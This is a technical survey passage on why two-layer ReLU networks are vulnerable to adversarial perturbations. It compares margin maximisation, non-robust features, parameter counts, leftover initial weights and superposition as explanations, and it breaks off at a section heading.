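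Robust networks exist for far larger datasets. If no two different inputs have an inner product above d/2 in absolute value, some network of the first kind with at least one neuron per point fits the data and withstands every change to an input of size up to √d/8. Random inputs very probably satisfy this condition in high dimensions, even if n is as large as some fixed power of d.

Under the stricter limit on n, however, every KKT point is fragile. There is a single vector

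z = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with η > 0,

such that subtracting z from any positive training point gives an output of −1 or less, and adding z to any negative training point gives an output of 1 or more. If each class makes up at least a fixed share of the data, the length of z is of order √(d/n). The n inputs are nearly perpendicular, so their signed sum has a length of about √(nd), and η only has to be of order 1/n.

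If n is proportional to d and the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the length of z stays bounded as d grows, while the lengths of the inputs and the distances between them grow like √d. If the inputs are random and n is as large as the theorem allows, the length of z grows roughly like the fourth root of d.

The constant in the proof is large. For two classes of equal size, it gives a bound of about 51√(d/n), which is shorter than the inputs only if n exceeds about 2,600. So the theorem guarantees little for small datasets, but the true distances can be much shorter than its bound.

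For perpendicular inputs and equal classes, one can check by hand that a network with just two hidden neurons is a KKT point. The first neuron has a positive outgoing weight, is active on the positive points and sits exactly at its threshold on the negative ones. The second is its mirror image. Where both are active, the network computes the linear function

u·x/d, where u = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

Its boundary is then exactly √(d/n) from every training point, and a change of twice that length completely reverses the output. The table compares this network with the two earlier designs for 16 points of each label in 100 dimensions, with the best scaling factors for each neuron.

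| Network | Squared weight norm | Distance from a training point to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with biases | 65 | 5.0 |
| One neuron per point, without biases | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Two neurons, a KKT point | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The distance to the boundary shrinks as the weights get smaller. The two-neuron network has the same boundary as the linear max-margin classifier for these points, so it is exactly as robust. No linear classifier is more robust here, so the guarantee for linear classifiers still holds. But a ReLU network can be more robust by a factor of √n/2, and the network at this KKT point lacks that advantage.

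### One perturbation for all inputs and all trained networks

The direction of z and the bound on its length depend only on the training data. The same perturbation, up to its sign, therefore works at every training point and against every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow can approach on that dataset, whatever the network's width or starting weights.

Large image classifiers show something similar. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes nearly imperceptible changes that each make a state-of-the-art network misclassify most natural images, and that also carry over well to other networks. Vardi and colleagues point to this similarity, which strengthens their account because many explanations of adversarial examples do not predict a shared direction. The match is imperfect because the attacker in the theorem needs to know the label to decide whether to add or subtract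 z, whereas a universal perturbation is the same for every image.

### The proof in three steps

The proof uses the KKT conditions, which fix the form of every neuron. If neuron j has outgoing weight vⱼ, its incoming weights and bias are

wⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢvⱼsᵢⱼxᵢ and bⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢvⱼsᵢⱼ.

Here λᵢ ≥ 0 is the multiplier of training point i, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active on that point, 0 if it is inactive, and between 0 and 1 inclusive at the threshold. Each neuron's incoming weights are therefore a combination of training inputs. In a positive neuron (one with a positive outgoing weight), positive points have nonnegative coefficients and negative points have nonpositive ones. In a negative neuron, the signs are reversed. Vardi and colleagues explain the argument for outgoing weights of +1 and −1, and the full proof covers all others.

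1. **All training points have an output of exactly 1 on the correct side.** Suppose that point i had a larger output. Its multiplier would then be zero, so no neuron's weights would contain xᵢ, and its output would come entirely from small inner products with other inputs. To add up to more than 1, these would require some other point r to have a coefficient above 3/(d + 1), summed over the neurons of one sign. But the inner product of xᵣ with itself is d, so a coefficient that large would push the output at r above 1, even after allowing for interference from all the other points. The multiplier of r would then be zero too, which contradicts its large coefficient.

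2. **Subtracting z from a positive point does not increase the output of any positive neuron.** The change in a neuron's input depends on the inner product of its weights with Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. For a positive neuron, each training input in the weights contributes d through its match with itself and loses at most np through its overlap with the others. The limit on n ensures that d is greater than np, so the inner product is never negative.

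3. **The same change increases the total output of the negative neurons by at least 2.** By the same calculation, their inputs rise. A negative neuron may be inactive at the positive point, in which case the first part of the change has no effect on the output. The KKT conditions limit how far below its threshold such a neuron can be, however, and a first stretch with η₁ = (p + 1)/(d − np) is enough to bring all of them up to it. After that, every further increase in input lowers the network's output. The coefficients of the negative neurons can't be too small, because these neurons have to produce an output of −1 on every negative point. A second stretch, with η₂ of order 1/n, therefore completes the increase of 2.

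The output starts at 1, the positive neurons add nothing, and the negative neurons subtract at least 2, so the result is at most −1. The argument for negative points is the same with the signs reversed.

The third step shows that, at a positive point, the negative neurons are close enough to their thresholds for one small change to the input to activate them together. The robust network prevents this with large negative biases. At a KKT point, each neuron's bias is a sum of the same coefficients that multiply the inputs, which keeps it from pushing the neuron far below its threshold.

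### Experiments beyond the limit on the number of points

Vardi and colleagues suspect that the limit on n is only a technical requirement of the proof, and tested this on synthetic data. They drew inputs uniformly from a sphere of radius √d, with d from 100 to 1,000, and labelled them at random. The number of training points ranged from d^0.5 to d^1.5, so the largest set had about 31,600 points in 1,000 dimensions. The networks had two layers and 1,000 hidden neurons.

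Gradients become very small late in training, so the researchers raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps and continued until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. They counted a point as lying on the margin if its output was within 10% of the smallest output. For each network, they multiplied each margin point by its label, summed the results, and measured how far the margin points had to move along this direction for the network's answer to change on all of them.

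The required distance was much smaller than √d at every sample size, and the results varied little across five random seeds. At n = d^0.5 all the training points were on the margin, and at larger sizes at least 92% were. A single small perturbation therefore changed the answer on almost all of the training set, even with many more points than the theorem covers.

The largest sets each contain 31,600 randomly labelled points in 1,000 dimensions. No linear classifier can be expected to fit that many, so these networks had to use their nonlinearity, yet perturbations along one shared direction still made them misclassify points. However, the known robust network needs one neuron for each point. Perhaps no network with 1,000 neurons could have fitted that many points robustly, in which case the implicit bias isn't the cause of the fragility.

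Vardi and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which they set n = d and varied the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons. The smallest successful perturbation was almost the same at every width. The widest networks had more than enough neurons to represent the robust solution, but training did not find it.

Random labels are a limitation of both experiments. With no rule to learn, the networks could only memorise, and neither experiment measures robustness on new points.

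### Fresh data from clusters

The earlier theorem concerns only training points, and it requires fewer training points than dimensions, so the fragility might be a side effect of having too little data. Frei and colleagues address both weaknesses in a version that replaces nearly perpendicular points with nearly perpendicular clusters, each of which may contain many points.

The data come from k Gaussian clusters with centres μ₁, …, μₖ of length √d. Each cluster has a fixed label, and the noise has standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. At σ = 1, a typical point is about as far from its cluster's centre as the centre is from the origin. The number of training points, n, must be at least k(ln d)², which is enough to include every cluster with high probability. For d = 10,000, this is about 85 points per cluster. n can also be much larger than d, because its upper limit grows faster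 than any power of d.

When d is large, every KKT point then classifies nearly all fresh points correctly with high probability over the training set, however many neurons it has. But it also changes its answer on nearly all fresh points when they are perturbed by a single vector proportional to Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, where yⱼ is the label of cluster j. This vector has length of order √(d/k) if each label belongs to at least a fixed share of the clusters.

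Frei and colleagues also construct a robust network for the same data. It has one neuron per cluster, with incoming weights 4μⱼ/d and a bias of −2. At a typical fresh point, only the neuron for the point's own cluster is active. The network labels nearly all fresh points correctly, even after perturbations of up to √d/8. No classifier can do better than order √d, because clusters with different labels are only that far apart.

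To see why the trained network is fragile, it helps to compare the robust network with the linear classifier

w = Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ/d.

Suppose there are 25 perpendicular clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with very little noise. At each cluster's centre, the linear classifier's output has the correct sign and magnitude 1. Its weight vector has length √(k/d), or 0.05, so a change of length 20 reaches the boundary. That change moves the input by only 4 along each of the 25 cluster directions, although the centres have length 100. Each move reduces the output's magnitude by 0.04, and together the 25 moves bring it to zero. In the robust network, moves of this size along the other 24 directions have no effect, because the neurons for those directions are inactive. A change of length 50 is needed to reach its boundary.

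Frei and colleagues prove that the KKT networks, although nonlinear, respond to all k directions at once much as the linear classifier does. Their outputs on new points are bounded by a constant, and moving a point a distance s along the shared direction changes the output by at least order s√(k/d).

The same property explains why these networks generalise well. Together, the positive neurons have large components along all the positive cluster centres, and the negative neurons along all the negative ones. A new point from any cluster therefore produces a strong response of the right sign. But an attacker can exploit all these components at once by moving the point slightly towards every cluster with the opposite label and away from every cluster with its own label.

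The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new point the label of the closest training point. When the clusters are tight, with σ = 1/√d, this rule also classifies nearly all new points correctly, and fooling it takes a change of order √d. The training set therefore contains enough information for a robust classifier, which is strong evidence that the fragility in this setting comes from the solution that training selects, not from a lack of data.

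The conflict depends on having many clusters. With only a few, √(d/k) is of the same order as √d, so the theorem gives no reason to think the trained network is much worse than the robust one.

### Assumptions about the data, the network and the attack

The limit on the number of clusters is strict. With p now standing for the largest absolute inner product between two cluster centres, the theorem requires

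k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10.

For perpendicular clusters with σ = 1/√d in 10,000 dimensions, this allows up to 26 clusters. With σ = 1, even two perpendicular clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions. The assumption also implies that a linear classifier can label nearly all the data correctly. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, including data that no linear classifier can separate. Both groups believe their results would hold if the inputs or centres had roughly equal lengths, rather than a length of exactly √d.

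Vardi and colleagues also give a version of their theorem for training sets of any size, in which only the points on the margin must meet the conditions. The other points have multipliers of zero, so they do not appear in the formulas for the weights. Frei and colleagues object that it isn't clear in advance when a trained network will have few enough margin points for this version to apply. In the experiments with random data, nearly all the points were on the margin, so this version does not explain the results for large n.

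Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, remove the limit on the number of points, but the fragility they study has a different source. They assume that all the data lie in a linear subspace, which leaves ℓ directions that no training input uses. Gradient descent changes a neuron's incoming weights only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the components of the weights in the unused directions keep their random starting values. If ℓ is sufficiently large compared with the number of neurons, and enough neurons of the opposing sign are active, an attacker can reverse the network's answer at any input in the subspace, including new ones, by changing the input in the unused directions. The length of this change is at most of the order of the network's output at that input times √(d/ℓ).

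Margin maximisation does not cause this vulnerability. At a KKT point, the incoming weights are combinations of training inputs and have no components in the unused directions, so the components left there from initialisation matter only because training stops before the limit. Melamed and colleagues show that starting with smaller weights or adding a sufficiently strong ℓ2 penalty also reduces the problem. Their result supports the claim that standard training produces fragile networks, but not that a large parameter-space margin is the reason.

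The theorems on KKT points apply to two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow with the logistic or exponential loss. Vardi and colleagues consider only ℓ2 attacks and leave deeper networks as an open question. The gap between robust and fragile networks can be much larger for ℓ∞ attacks. In the first example with d = 10,000, changing every coordinate by 0.02 is enough to reach the decision boundary of the network without biases, whereas the network with biases withstands any change of less than 50 per coordinate.

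Margin maximisation doesn't make every ReLU network fragile. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a two-neuron network with two training points on a line, where gradient flow approaches the most robust boundary. Even on clustered data, robustness depends on the activation function and on what the network is trained to predict. In experiments in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), networks with a modified activation function withstood ℓ2 attacks that fooled ReLU networks. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that training a ReLU network to identify the individual clusters can produce a robust classifier.

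## The case that adversarial examples have other causes

The theorems on KKT points prove that margin maximisation can make a ReLU network fragile, but only for data with a particular structure. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data, a shortage of parameters, weights left over from random initialisation, or the way networks pack many features into few dimensions. A shortage of parameters would make networks fragile under any training method, but implicit bias may determine which patterns a network uses, how much of its random initialisation remains after training, and how tightly it packs its features.

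### Predictive patterns that are easy to alter

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable because they use real patterns in the data that people do not notice. A feature can be any function of the input. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if an attack within the perturbation budget can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness, so it does not discourage reliance on non-robust ones.

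Their main evidence comes from relabelled images. For each training image, they picked a target class, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary trained network assigned it to that class, and labelled it as that class. Almost every image in the resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled ones.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
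|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because its images' visible content consistently points to the wrong class, as if every dog were labeled "cat". A network that relied on this content would do worse than guessing on the test images. The perturbations must therefore contain information that also predicts the class of ordinary images.

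This may also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. Attacks made for the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset on which ordinary training produces a robust network. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the two images had almost the same representation in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. This keeps the features that the robust network uses and should break the correlation between the other features and the label. A network trained on the new images without any attacks had good accuracy both on the ordinary test set and under attack. When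 they used an ordinary network for the matching step, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

This second experiment is harder to reconcile with the implicit-bias account, because only the data changed, not the training method. It refutes the idea that gradient descent makes networks fragile regardless of the data. But the ReLU theorems do not imply this, since they depend on data with many nearly perpendicular directions. The robust dataset's robustness also comes from adversarial training, which determined the features that remained in it.

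Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and that a new network learns nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", or blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust features are useful in general, because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels.

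Whether the data explanation competes with implicit bias depends on whether accuracy and robustness conflict. They do conflict for two Gaussian classes with unequal noise, as in the earlier example where the most accurate weights, (1, 40), had a robust accuracy of 9%. Ilyas and colleagues analyse ℓ2 adversarial training in this setting and find that, for small budgets, it replaces the noise covariance Σ with

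½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²),

where λ depends on the budget. With λ = 10, the learned variance of the quieter coordinate in that example rises from 0.0025 to 0.117, while that of the noisier one rises only from 1 to 1.19. The best weights for the new variances are roughly equal. Without adversarial training, any method that finds the most accurate classifier here will be fragile, so no appeal to implicit bias is necessary.

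In other datasets, accuracy and robustness don't conflict. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe one that many classifiers label perfectly, including a perfectly robust one. Standard losses still lead to a fragile classifier, so accuracy can't explain why that one is selected. The clustered data of Frei and colleagues are similar, because the linear function Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ·x/d is a useful feature but much less robust than a ReLU network that fits the same clusters. The feature exists in the data, but explaining why the network relies on it requires a theorem about training.

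### Deriving the relabelling result from margin maximisation

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that implicit bias can produce the outcome of the relabelling experiment. They start from an earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues on two-layer networks with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a constant between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero. If the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, gradient flow tends towards a network whose boundary is linear. The network's answer on an input x is then the sign of

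Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ xᵢ·x,

where the λᵢ are positive and differ by at most a bounded factor if the inputs have similar lengths. The strongest ℓ2 attack on this boundary moves the input along Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, or in the opposite direction. So each perturbation, however much it looks like noise, is a weighted sum of all the training inputs multiplied by their labels. It is close to the universal perturbation z in the fragility theorem of Vardi and colleagues.

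Now train a second network on the perturbed inputs with their new labels tᵢ. If they are still nearly perpendicular, the same theorem applies, and the second network's answer is the sign of

Σᵢ λ′ᵢtᵢ xᵢ·x / Σᵢ λ′ᵢ + ε (Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ xᵢ·x) / ‖Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ‖₂.

The left-hand term comes from the mislabeled images. The right-hand term comes from the perturbations and equals the first network's decision function times a positive number. If the new labels are random, the contributions to the left-hand term mostly cancel. For a test input that correlates weakly with all the training inputs, the left-hand term is at most of order d/n, while the right-hand term is of order d/√n at the largest perturbation budget the theorem allows. The right-hand term is therefore larger by a factor of order √n, or about 100 for 10,000 training points. Inputs that closely resemble a few training points can be exceptions.

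Kumano and colleagues also placed the perturbations on pure noise, so that no visible content could help. A network trained on 10,000 such inputs in 10,000 dimensions classified 99% of the original synthetic data correctly, compared with 50% for a network trained on the noise alone. When they perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs toward random target labels, training on ℓ2 perturbations gave a test accuracy of 77.1%, and even perturbations that changed only a few pixels gave 54.9%. Training on perturbed noise left CIFAR-10 accuracy near 10%, the level of chance.

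The derivation assumes infinitely long training and a perturbation budget of order at most √(d/n), whereas experimenters usually let the budget grow like √d. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), by the same team, removes most of these restrictions. It covers any data distribution, perturbation size and length of training, and it allows ordinary ReLUs. However, it requires a network so wide that its weights hardly move from their starting values, with a width that grows at least like d². Each perturbation is again close to a weighted sum of the labelled training inputs, and under some further conditions the two networks give the same answers.

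That second derivation does not use a maximum margin. Both derivations rely on gradient descent building up weights by adding multiples of training inputs, which leaves a trace of the training set in every gradient. So the relabelling experiment is compatible with the implicit-bias account but provides little evidence for it, because networks far from the max-margin limit should behave the same way.

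### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

A network might also be fragile because it is too small to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider functions with p adjustable parameters and n training points in d dimensions. The labels lie between −1 and 1, and σ² is the part of their variance that the inputs cannot predict. Suppose that f fits the training labels more closely than this noise should allow, with a mean squared error of at most σ² − γ. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the Lipschitz constant of f, which is the largest change in its output per unit change in the input, is at least of order

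(γ/σ) √(nd/p).

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n points, but with p = n the bound grows like √d. Keeping the function smooth takes about nd parameters, or d times as many.

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. For labels of ±1 chosen at random, the argument runs as follows:

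1. Fix a function with Lipschitz constant L. It cannot be close to +1 on a good share of inputs and close to −1 on another good share, so one of these two regions has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. Both labels occur often, so the function fits all n points with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. Logarithmic factors aside, a family with p parameters behaves like a collection of exp(p) different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

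MNIST has 60,000 training images. Bubeck and Sellke guess that its effective dimension is between 15 and 150, well below its 784 pixels, because images of digits vary in relatively few ways. At an effective dimension of 100, √(nd/p) is 10 for a network with 60,000 parameters and falls to 1 at six million. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to one billion. Bubeck and Sellke describe these comparisons as highly speculative.

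The law describes scaling, and its proven constants are far too small to settle such cases. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the bound with a factor of 1/512 and a logarithm next to p. If the other constants are set to 1, a network with as many parameters as training points would need inputs with about a million dimensions before the bound guaranteed a Lipschitz constant above 1. The same paper extends the law to other kinds of data, such as inputs that depend on one another in sequence, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption.

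Bubeck and Sellke's law covers every function in the family, so implicit bias can neither cause nor prevent the effect. But the law gives only a necessary condition for smoothness. Vardi and colleagues' theorem holds at any width, and their robust network with one neuron per training point has n(d + 2) parameters, which matches the number Bubeck and Sellke require. So a shortage of parameters can't explain the fragility in those examples.

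The law also requires noisy labels, but the clustered data of Frei and colleagues has no label noise. Bubeck and Sellke believe that noiseless versions might hold, but that proving them would require studying how training works as well as what a network can represent. Their bound is also on the function's steepest slope anywhere, which could occur far from any typical input.

The evidence that larger networks are more robust comes mostly from adversarial training, while the ReLU theorems concern ordinary training. Both accounts could therefore be right. Size may limit what adversarial training can achieve, and implicit bias may keep ordinary training from using a large network's capacity. Bubeck and Sellke note that one could avoid the law's constraint by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. This agrees with the benefit of early stopping that Donhauser and colleagues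 found in linear classifiers.

### Weights left over from initialisation

Networks with random weights already have adversarial examples. Take a wide two-layer ReLU network with h hidden neurons and d-dimensional inputs of length √d. Each neuron starts with random incoming weights of length about 1 and an outgoing weight of ±1/√h. On a typical input, the output has size about 0.7, and its gradient with respect to the input has length about 0.7. If the network is nearly linear nearby, a change of length about 1 along the gradient is enough to flip the sign of the output, while the input itself has length 100 when d is 10,000. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that this works by showing that most such networks are almost linear over large regions. Other researchers have extended the result to many deeper random networks.

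As Melamed and colleagues point out, trained networks are not random, so these results do not explain why fragility survives training. In their own setting, part of the network does remain random, namely the weights in the ℓ input directions that the data leave unused. Let a be the share of hidden neurons that are active on a given input. With standard initialisation, the slope of the network in the unused directions is, with high probability, at least

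√(aℓ/2d).

If half the neurons are active and half the directions are unused, this is about 0.35 in any dimension. The outputs do not grow large enough to compensate, because once the smallest correct-side output reaches about log² d, the gradient of the loss is so small that training effectively stops. A point on the margin therefore has a modest output, and a modest change to the input can reverse the output's sign even though the input has length √d.

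Real images nearly satisfy the assumption about unused directions. Melamed and colleagues report that 95% of the variance lies in 153 of the 784 directions in MNIST and 216 of the 3,072 in CIFAR-10.

Their two remedies, smaller initial weights and an ℓ2 penalty, both reduce the slope in the unused directions. If the initial weights have standard deviation β, this slope is at most β√(2aℓ). If MNIST digits lay exactly in 153 dimensions and half the neurons were active, the standard choice, β = 1/√d, would allow a slope of up to 0.90, while β = 1/(d√2) would allow at most 0.023. With the smaller weights, a linear estimate suggests that reversing an output of 1 would take a change of length at least 44, compared with a typical input length of 28.

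The ℓ2 penalty shrinks the unused weights by the same factor at every step because no training signal opposes it. If that factor is 0.9999, the weights take about 37,000 steps to shrink to the level reached with the smaller initialisation.

The proof that an adversarial example exists requires far more unused directions than neurons. For 784-pixel images, this limits the network to at most three hidden neurons, although the bounds on the slope hold at any width. Melamed and colleagues tested the idea on three-layer networks, using MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted attacks and with attacks in the unused directions, but had almost no effect on attacks within the directions the data use.

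Those remaining attacks need a different explanation, and so does transfer between networks. The perturbation in the theorem is a combination of one network's random initial weights, so it should have little effect on a network with different initial weights. But adversarial examples for images often fool other networks. The universal perturbation of Vardi and colleagues depends only on the training data, which is much more consistent with transfer.

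Leftover weights matter only before the max-margin limit, so this explanation competes with margin maximisation. In practice both could contribute, with leftover weights making the network vulnerable in some directions and learned weights making it vulnerable in others.

### Features that share dimensions

Researchers who study the internal workings of networks often describe a layer's activity as a sum of features, each with its own direction. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store many more features than this by letting the directions overlap. If feature i has activity aᵢ and unit direction vᵢ, the network reads feature j as

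aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ vᵢ·vⱼ.

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an adversary can activate many of them slightly. Suppose a hundred features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2. Raising each by 0.05 raises the reading of the target by 1. If the adversary can control the features separately, this takes a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5, while raising the target directly by the same amount would take one of length 1.

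In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each is rarely active, so the researchers controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present, from 100% to 10% of the time. Each adversarial perturbation had a tenth of the average length of an input. In one version of the test, vulnerability and the number of features stored per unit had a correlation of about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per unit. In a comparison of two networks, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

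For real image classifiers the evidence is less direct, because nobody knows the true features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity with a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They applied the autoencoders to versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer network, trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage, an iterative attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much superposition contributes, because they could not manipulate it in ResNet18. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that the toy models and ResNet18 rely on different proxies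 for superposition.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against a simple causal link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. They estimate how many neurons a layer would need to store its features without interference, based on how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity is spread over its dictionary. Adversarial training increased this number while making the network more robust on simple tasks with ample capacity, but decreased it on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The pattern held for several architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. If superposition were the main cause of fragility, networks should not gain superposition as they become more robust. The estimate depends on how well the autoencoder finds the real features, but so does the evidence from ResNet18. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*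 (2026) studies the question using synthetic data whose robust and non-robust features are known in advance.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They trained linear networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, after passing the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The attacks they found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction predicted from the overlaps. That match alone is weak evidence, because the best ℓ2 attack on any linear network follows from its weights in the same way.

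The control experiments are more informative. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. With the layer's size fixed, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. The structure of the data also affected how often attacks transferred between networks. Only 5% transferred when the inputs were uncorrelated, because networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently. The rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

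Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers (a common type of image classifier) that had a narrow layer before the output. They measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effects on classes other than the original and the target. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. But attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so forced overlap between the classes isn't the only weakness of these networks.

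Implicit bias could be one source of the overlap. Stevinson and colleagues note that gradient-based training tends to produce representations that use few dimensions, especially with regularisation. They trained transformers without a narrow layer on CIFAR-10 and varied the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. As they increased it, the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Margin maximisation also favours small weights, so it may have a similar effect, but this experiment did not test margins.

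The ReLU theorems involve an effect related to superposition. For 32 perpendicular training points, the KKT network with two hidden neurons merges 16 points into each neuron, while the robust network gives every point its own. In each merged neuron, many small changes add up, as they do in superposition. This doesn't meet Stevinson and colleagues' definition of superposition, which requires that the network can still recover the individual features, because the 16 points merged into a neuron can't be told apart. The merging also happens when there are plenty of spare neurons, so a shortage of neurons doesn't cause it.

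The superposition and initialisation accounts suggest different effects of weight decay. Melamed and colleagues prove that it removes leftover random weights, which should make networks more robust, while the transformer experiment suggests that it increases interference. The results are compatible because, in that experiment, Stevinson and colleagues measured how closely attacks followed the overlaps, not how large the attacks had to be. Weight decay could make networks less vulnerable in directions that the data leave unused but easier to attack along the learned features.

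## Whether the margin or the learned features are to blame

On clustered data, every solution that gradient flow can approach with a two-layer ReLU network is fragile. This could be due to margin maximisation or to the features the network learns. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Hancheng Min and René Vidal attribute it to the features. They argue that each neuron learns the average of a whole class instead of the separate groups within it, and that a different activation function corrects this. A network with that activation function still maximises a margin, so margin maximisation alone cannot make a network fragile. For ordinary ReLU networks, however, the two explanations are hard to separate, because merging features is also how such a network keeps its weights small, which margin maximisation favours.

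### Averages and individual centres

Min and Vidal use nearly the same data as Frei and colleagues, rescaled so that the cluster centres have length 1. There are K subclasses with perpendicular centres μ₁, …, μ_K, and the noise around each centre has typical length α. The first K₁ subclasses have label +1 and the other K₂ have label −1. The network sees only these labels during training.

They compare two classifiers. One has a neuron for each class, aligned with the average of its centres:

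ReLU(Σ₊ μₖ·x) − ReLU(Σ₋ μₖ·x),

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are sums over the positive and negative subclasses. The other has a neuron for each subclass and raises its output to a power p:

Σ₊ ReLU(μₖ·x)ᵖ − Σ₋ ReLU(μₖ·x)ᵖ.

In high dimensions with little noise, both classifiers label nearly all new points correctly, but they respond very differently to attacks. At a positive centre, the averaging classifier outputs 1. The attack that Frei and colleagues describe, with an ℓ2 budget r, moves the point by r/√K along every centre direction at once. This lowers the output by r√K, so it reaches zero at r = 1/√K.

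The same attack barely affects the second classifier when p is 3. With 50 subclasses of each label and r = 0.5, the output of the point's own neuron falls from 1 to 0.95³, or 0.86. Each of the 50 negative neurons outputs only 0.05³, or 0.006 in total. The attacker does better by moving straight towards a single negative centre, which is √2 away, and reaches the boundary halfway, at a distance of √2/2.

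The table gives the shortest distance from any centre to the boundary, with the subclasses split as evenly as possible between the labels.

| Subclasses, K | Neurons aligned with class averages | Neurons aligned with single subclasses, p = 1 | Neurons aligned with single subclasses, p ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

With p = 1 and no biases, separate neurons help very little, because many weak responses from neurons of the opposite class still add up. A robust classifier needs both separate features and a way to suppress weak responses. Frei and colleagues' robust network suppresses them with negative biases, and Min and Vidal's classifier uses the power p.

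Min and Vidal (2025) prove in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Gaussian mixture models) that no classifier can reliably withstand attacks much larger than √2/2, because centres with different labels are only √2 apart. Attacks of size √2/2 make every classifier fail on at least the smaller class's share of the data, which is half if the classes are equal in size. The most accurate classifier for these data approximately picks the label of the nearest centre and withstands attacks of almost √2/2, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict here.

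### How the polynomial ReLU changes alignment

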